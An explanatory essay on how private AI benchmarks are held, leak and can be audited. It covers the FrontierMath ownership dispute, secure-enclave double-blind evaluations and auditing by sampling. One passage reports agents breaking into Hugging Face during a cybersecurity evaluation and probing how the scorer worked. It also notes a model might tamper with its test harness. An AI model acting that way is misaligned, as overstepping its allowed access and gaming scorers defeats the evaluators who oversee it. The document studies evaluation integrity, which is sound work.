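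Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards have a similar structure without that independence. Experts write unpublished test sets, and Scale blocks models that may already have been exposed to the prompts. It describes its general methods but not the task details, and external review was only planned when Truong and colleagues wrote. Scale also sells training data to AI developers. If its training data and tests share patterns, a client's model could gain an advantage even if no task leaks. Scale can disclose this conflict of interest by publishing its test design, but readers still couldn't tell from the design how much the conflict affects scores. NIST's reputation therefore probably owes at least as much to its independence as to its published protocols.

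Publishing a benchmark's design also reveals little about individual tasks. SWE-Bench Pro's builders explained clearly how they chose projects and tested repairs, but readers could not have learned from that explanation that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Readers also can't tell from a design whether the hidden tasks match their description or how many runs the evaluator discarded.

### Who owned FrontierMath

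FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, tests answers rather than agents, but it is the best-documented dispute over who controls a private benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced it in November 2024. In Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the organisation later explained that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems and owned all of them:

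| | 250 problems | 50 held-out problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Can OpenAI see the problems? | Yes | Yes |
| Can OpenAI see the solutions? | Yes | No |

Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results. But it could not share the problems or answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, so OpenAI could study material that its competitors could not.

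The public learned this in stages. Epoch's contract barred it from naming OpenAI publicly without OpenAI's permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but got it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model in December. Epoch then announced the partnership without explaining who owned the problems or could see them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that an AI company was paying for the work, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them that much.

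OpenAI had claimed a score of about 25% for o3. Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who confirmed that OpenAI had tested o3 on its own copy of the problems and that Epoch had not yet verified the result.

OpenAI said that it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch's reply in the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* mentioned a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and a commenter urged Epoch to get it in writing. None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders had to take its word that it hadn't. A commenter on *some lessons from the openai frontiermath debacle* pointed out that a developer that can run a private benchmark at any time can use the scores to steer its work, even if it never trains on the problems.

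In the LessWrong discussion, Epoch called the held-out set "unseen", which made it sound like a stronger safeguard than it was. When Epoch published its clarification, it was still finalising the set and planned to give OpenAI the problems without the solutions. OpenAI's mathematicians or models could still try to solve them. Fifty problems are also very few for detecting an unfair advantage. If a model solved 25% of the other 250 problems, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap only if the model solved six or fewer of the 50.

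Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. This addresses the contributors' complaint and takes little effort, but it doesn't change who owns the problems.

### How hidden tasks get out

Even an evaluator with no conflict of interest has to show the tasks to somebody. Truong and colleagues contrast AI models with students, who see an exam question once and forget most of it. When a model runs on its developer's servers, every request sends the full text of the task to the developer, who could store it.

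Testing an agent sends the model's developer far more than a question. When an agent works on a start-up's private code, every file it opens and every repair it tries goes to the developer in the next request. After eight attempts, the developer might have a large part of the codebase and eight proposed solutions. It still wouldn't have the tests, as long as the validator runs somewhere the agent can't read. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) notes that outside tests at Google have long been protected by contracts and "zero-logging" rules, under which the developer keeps no record of the prompts. An evaluator can't easily confirm that such a rule worked.

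Kapoor and colleagues published all the logs from their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, about 2.5 billion tokens, so that other researchers could study how agents behave. Publishing the logs from a hidden test set would reveal its tasks, because a log contains the instructions, the files the agent read and often a working solution. The evaluator therefore has to choose between letting outsiders search the logs for cheating and keeping the tasks secret.

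People can also leak tasks. Someone has to write each task, someone else should review it, and experts have to see it in full so that evaluators can time their work on it. Checking a hidden set more carefully therefore means that more people know what is in it.

An agent with internet access can leak private material even when no person is careless. If it pastes an error message from private code into a search engine, the search company then has that text. Some agents also look for information about the test itself. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, METR found that they seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked rather than in stealing the answers.

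### Secret prompts for a secret model

Evaluators can run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own machines without sending the tasks to the developer. Developers of proprietary models rarely allow this because the weights are valuable. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners announced a trial of a third option, in which the model is tested on a machine that neither side can look into. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) is the participants' own report on the trial.

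The machine is a secure enclave. Its chips encrypt everything in memory with a key that they create at start-up and destroy at shutdown, so the cloud company that runs the machine can't read the contents. The chips also sign a hash, a short fingerprint of the software they have loaded. In outline, an evaluation works like this:

1. One side starts the enclave, and both sides check that its fingerprint matches the software they agreed on.
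2. Each side uploads its code and its secret material, which is the model for the developer and the prompts for the evaluator.
3. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret passages if a program confirms that those passages call only approved functions that can't send data out.
4. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side they have agreed on.

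AVERI, an institute that audits AI systems, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and they covered hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and judged them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. Trask and colleagues give no scores for either test, so the pilot is evidence only about the testing method.

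According to the participants, it was the first such test in which both sides had something real to lose. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used the same software, PySyft, but involved only public material (the old model GPT-2 and part of a public data set), according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

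The enclave reduced the need for trust but left quite a lot of it in place:

| Who had to trust | Whom | To do what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AVERI and the Singapore institute | Google | Not copy the prompts through code they couldn't inspect, and verify the fingerprint honestly |
| Google | The evaluators and the enclave software | Not carry the model's weights out |
| Both sides | The chip makers, Intel and NVIDIA | Keep the chips' secret keys safe and not collude with the cloud company |
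| The public | The evaluators | Choose good prompts and judge the answers fairly |

The first row is the most important. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against them, and the cloud company is normally a third party. Here Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the fingerprint. The safeguard in step 3 was also incomplete. Google could not easily rewrite its software to use only open-source functions, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these limits, although they still promise "cryptographic guarantees" in their abstract. The pilot probably gave good protection against prompts accidentally ending up in training data, the more likely danger, and weaker protection against a deliberate attempt by Google to obtain them.

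Such systems are easy to get wrong in the details. The security company Trail of Bits audited one that WhatsApp uses to process private messages with AI. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them serious enough that attackers could have bypassed the privacy protections.

Extending the method to agents looks feasible for some tasks and very hard for others. The pilot involved sending in prompts and getting text back. For a repair such as `kernS`, the evaluator could also put the code, the harness and the tests into the enclave, and the agent would need no outside connection. This would not work for a task that requires web searches, because each search carries information out. The largest models are also an obstacle, because they would need many protected machines working together, while the pilot used a single NVIDIA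 H100 chip. Trask and colleagues name this as their next step. They also suggest that an enclave could halt if a model tampered with its harness. But an agent changes files and runs new programs as part of its job, so the evaluator would first have to distinguish permitted changes from tampering.

Double-blind testing also has a drawback for the developer. Google could not see the prompts or the responses, so it could not have spotted an unfair question or a wrong verdict. The public still can't inspect any more than it could before.

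### Letting outsiders check a private test

The simplest way to deal with conflicts of interest is to give the tasks to an organisation with no stake in the result. NIST does this for face recognition, and MLCommons administers AILuminate privately. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private official test prompts for each language. The benchmark also has reserve prompts to replace used ones, but MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) says it will degrade over time anyway. Even an independent organisation has to send its prompts to the developers' servers unless it uses open models or an enclave.

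Controlling who holds a hidden test set doesn't expose broken tasks, but an outside auditor can find them by checking a random sample. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a sample of 10 has a 97% chance of including at least one. If the auditor checks 59 tasks and finds none broken, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the set are broken. Both figures assume that the auditor recognises a broken task, which may take an experienced engineer several hours for a software repair. The auditor should draw the sample, because an evaluator who picks the tasks can pick good ones.

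Evaluators can also publish hidden tasks once they retire them, as the General Video Game AI contest did after each round. Outsiders can then check everything, including the logs, but by then people may already have used the scores to choose a product or set a policy. A year's delay is also long when leading agents change every few months.

Outsiders can immediately inspect public sister tasks written in the same way as the hidden ones. If they find that the public tests require function names that the task descriptions don't state, the evaluator knows to look for the same flaw in the private set. These findings apply to the hidden tasks only to the extent that the two sets are similar. Outsiders can't verify that similarity on their own, but an auditor could by comparing a few tasks from each set.

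Here is what each arrangement offers, and what it costs a small developer or an academic group:

| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | Cost to small groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent custody | That no developer controls the test | Developers wait for the custodian to run their agent and learn little about why it failed |
| Auditor access | The share of broken tasks | Benchmark builders must pay expert reviewers and trust them with the tasks |
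| Delayed release | Everything, but late | Builders need new tasks for every round |
| Public sister tasks | The format, the validator and typical faults | Builders write many more tasks than they score |
| Secure enclave | That the agreed software ran | Both sides need legal agreements, security engineers and time for code review |

The enclave is probably the least accessible of these options. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computation, but Trask and colleagues identify the legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. A university group with two hundred tasks usually lacks the departments that Google has for both.

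### The case for openness

Some researchers would rather publish everything and keep adding new tasks as the old ones leak. They argue, in Truong and colleagues' summary, that any hidden component reduces oversight and favours people with privileged access. FrontierMath is a good example of the problem with privileged access.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, argues in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) that private methods, code and data make evaluations harder for others to scrutinise or build on. Building an evaluation takes a lot of work, and a group that can reuse existing tasks and environments can spend its effort on expert knowledge and checking instead. This matters most to groups without the resources to build everything themselves.

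The guide rebuilds a public task as an example. According to a Korean summary, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), the agent has to fit curves to the peaks in measurements of graphene, a form of carbon, and calculate a ratio that indicates defects. A script that only read the peak heights got the ratio right on all eight tasks, so a validator that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks. The guide adds a check on the fitted values. In 11 of the 13 failures it examines by the model gpt-oss-120b, the agent had produced no results file, which was not clear from the scores alone.

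Those discoveries required access to the validator and the logs, which the authors had because they built the task. A careful private evaluator could have found the same faults. But openness lets more people look for faults, including people who want to prove the builders wrong.

The guide covers the task, environment, validator, logs and results separately, and sets out which to make public and which to protect. This is more useful than labelling a whole benchmark public or private. A harness, for instance, can nearly always be public because it contains no answers, and publishing it would have prevented much of the confusion over scores from different harnesses.

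Even open evaluations can be expensive. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (Chen, Rabanser and colleagues) reports that several agents cost tens of thousands of dollars each to test on the ExploitBench benchmark, not counting engineers' time. An academic group may be free to reproduce such a score but unable to afford it. Shared infrastructure helps with part of this. *Evaluating agents entirely on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes testing six open models on a private engineering benchmark using only Hugging Face's machines. The group running such a test needs no powerful computer of its own, but it has to trust the host with the tasks.

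A reasonable compromise for an academic group with a few hundred tasks and little money is to publish the harness, the scoring rules and perhaps 50 similar tasks, and to ask another university to check a random sample of the hidden ones. The group can run open models on its own or rented machines without showing the tasks to the models' developers. Testing a proprietary model exposes the tasks to its developer, so the group should save some unused tasks for its most important comparisons and publish the used ones when it retires them. If a program generates the tasks, the group can also publish the program and keep only the seed secret.
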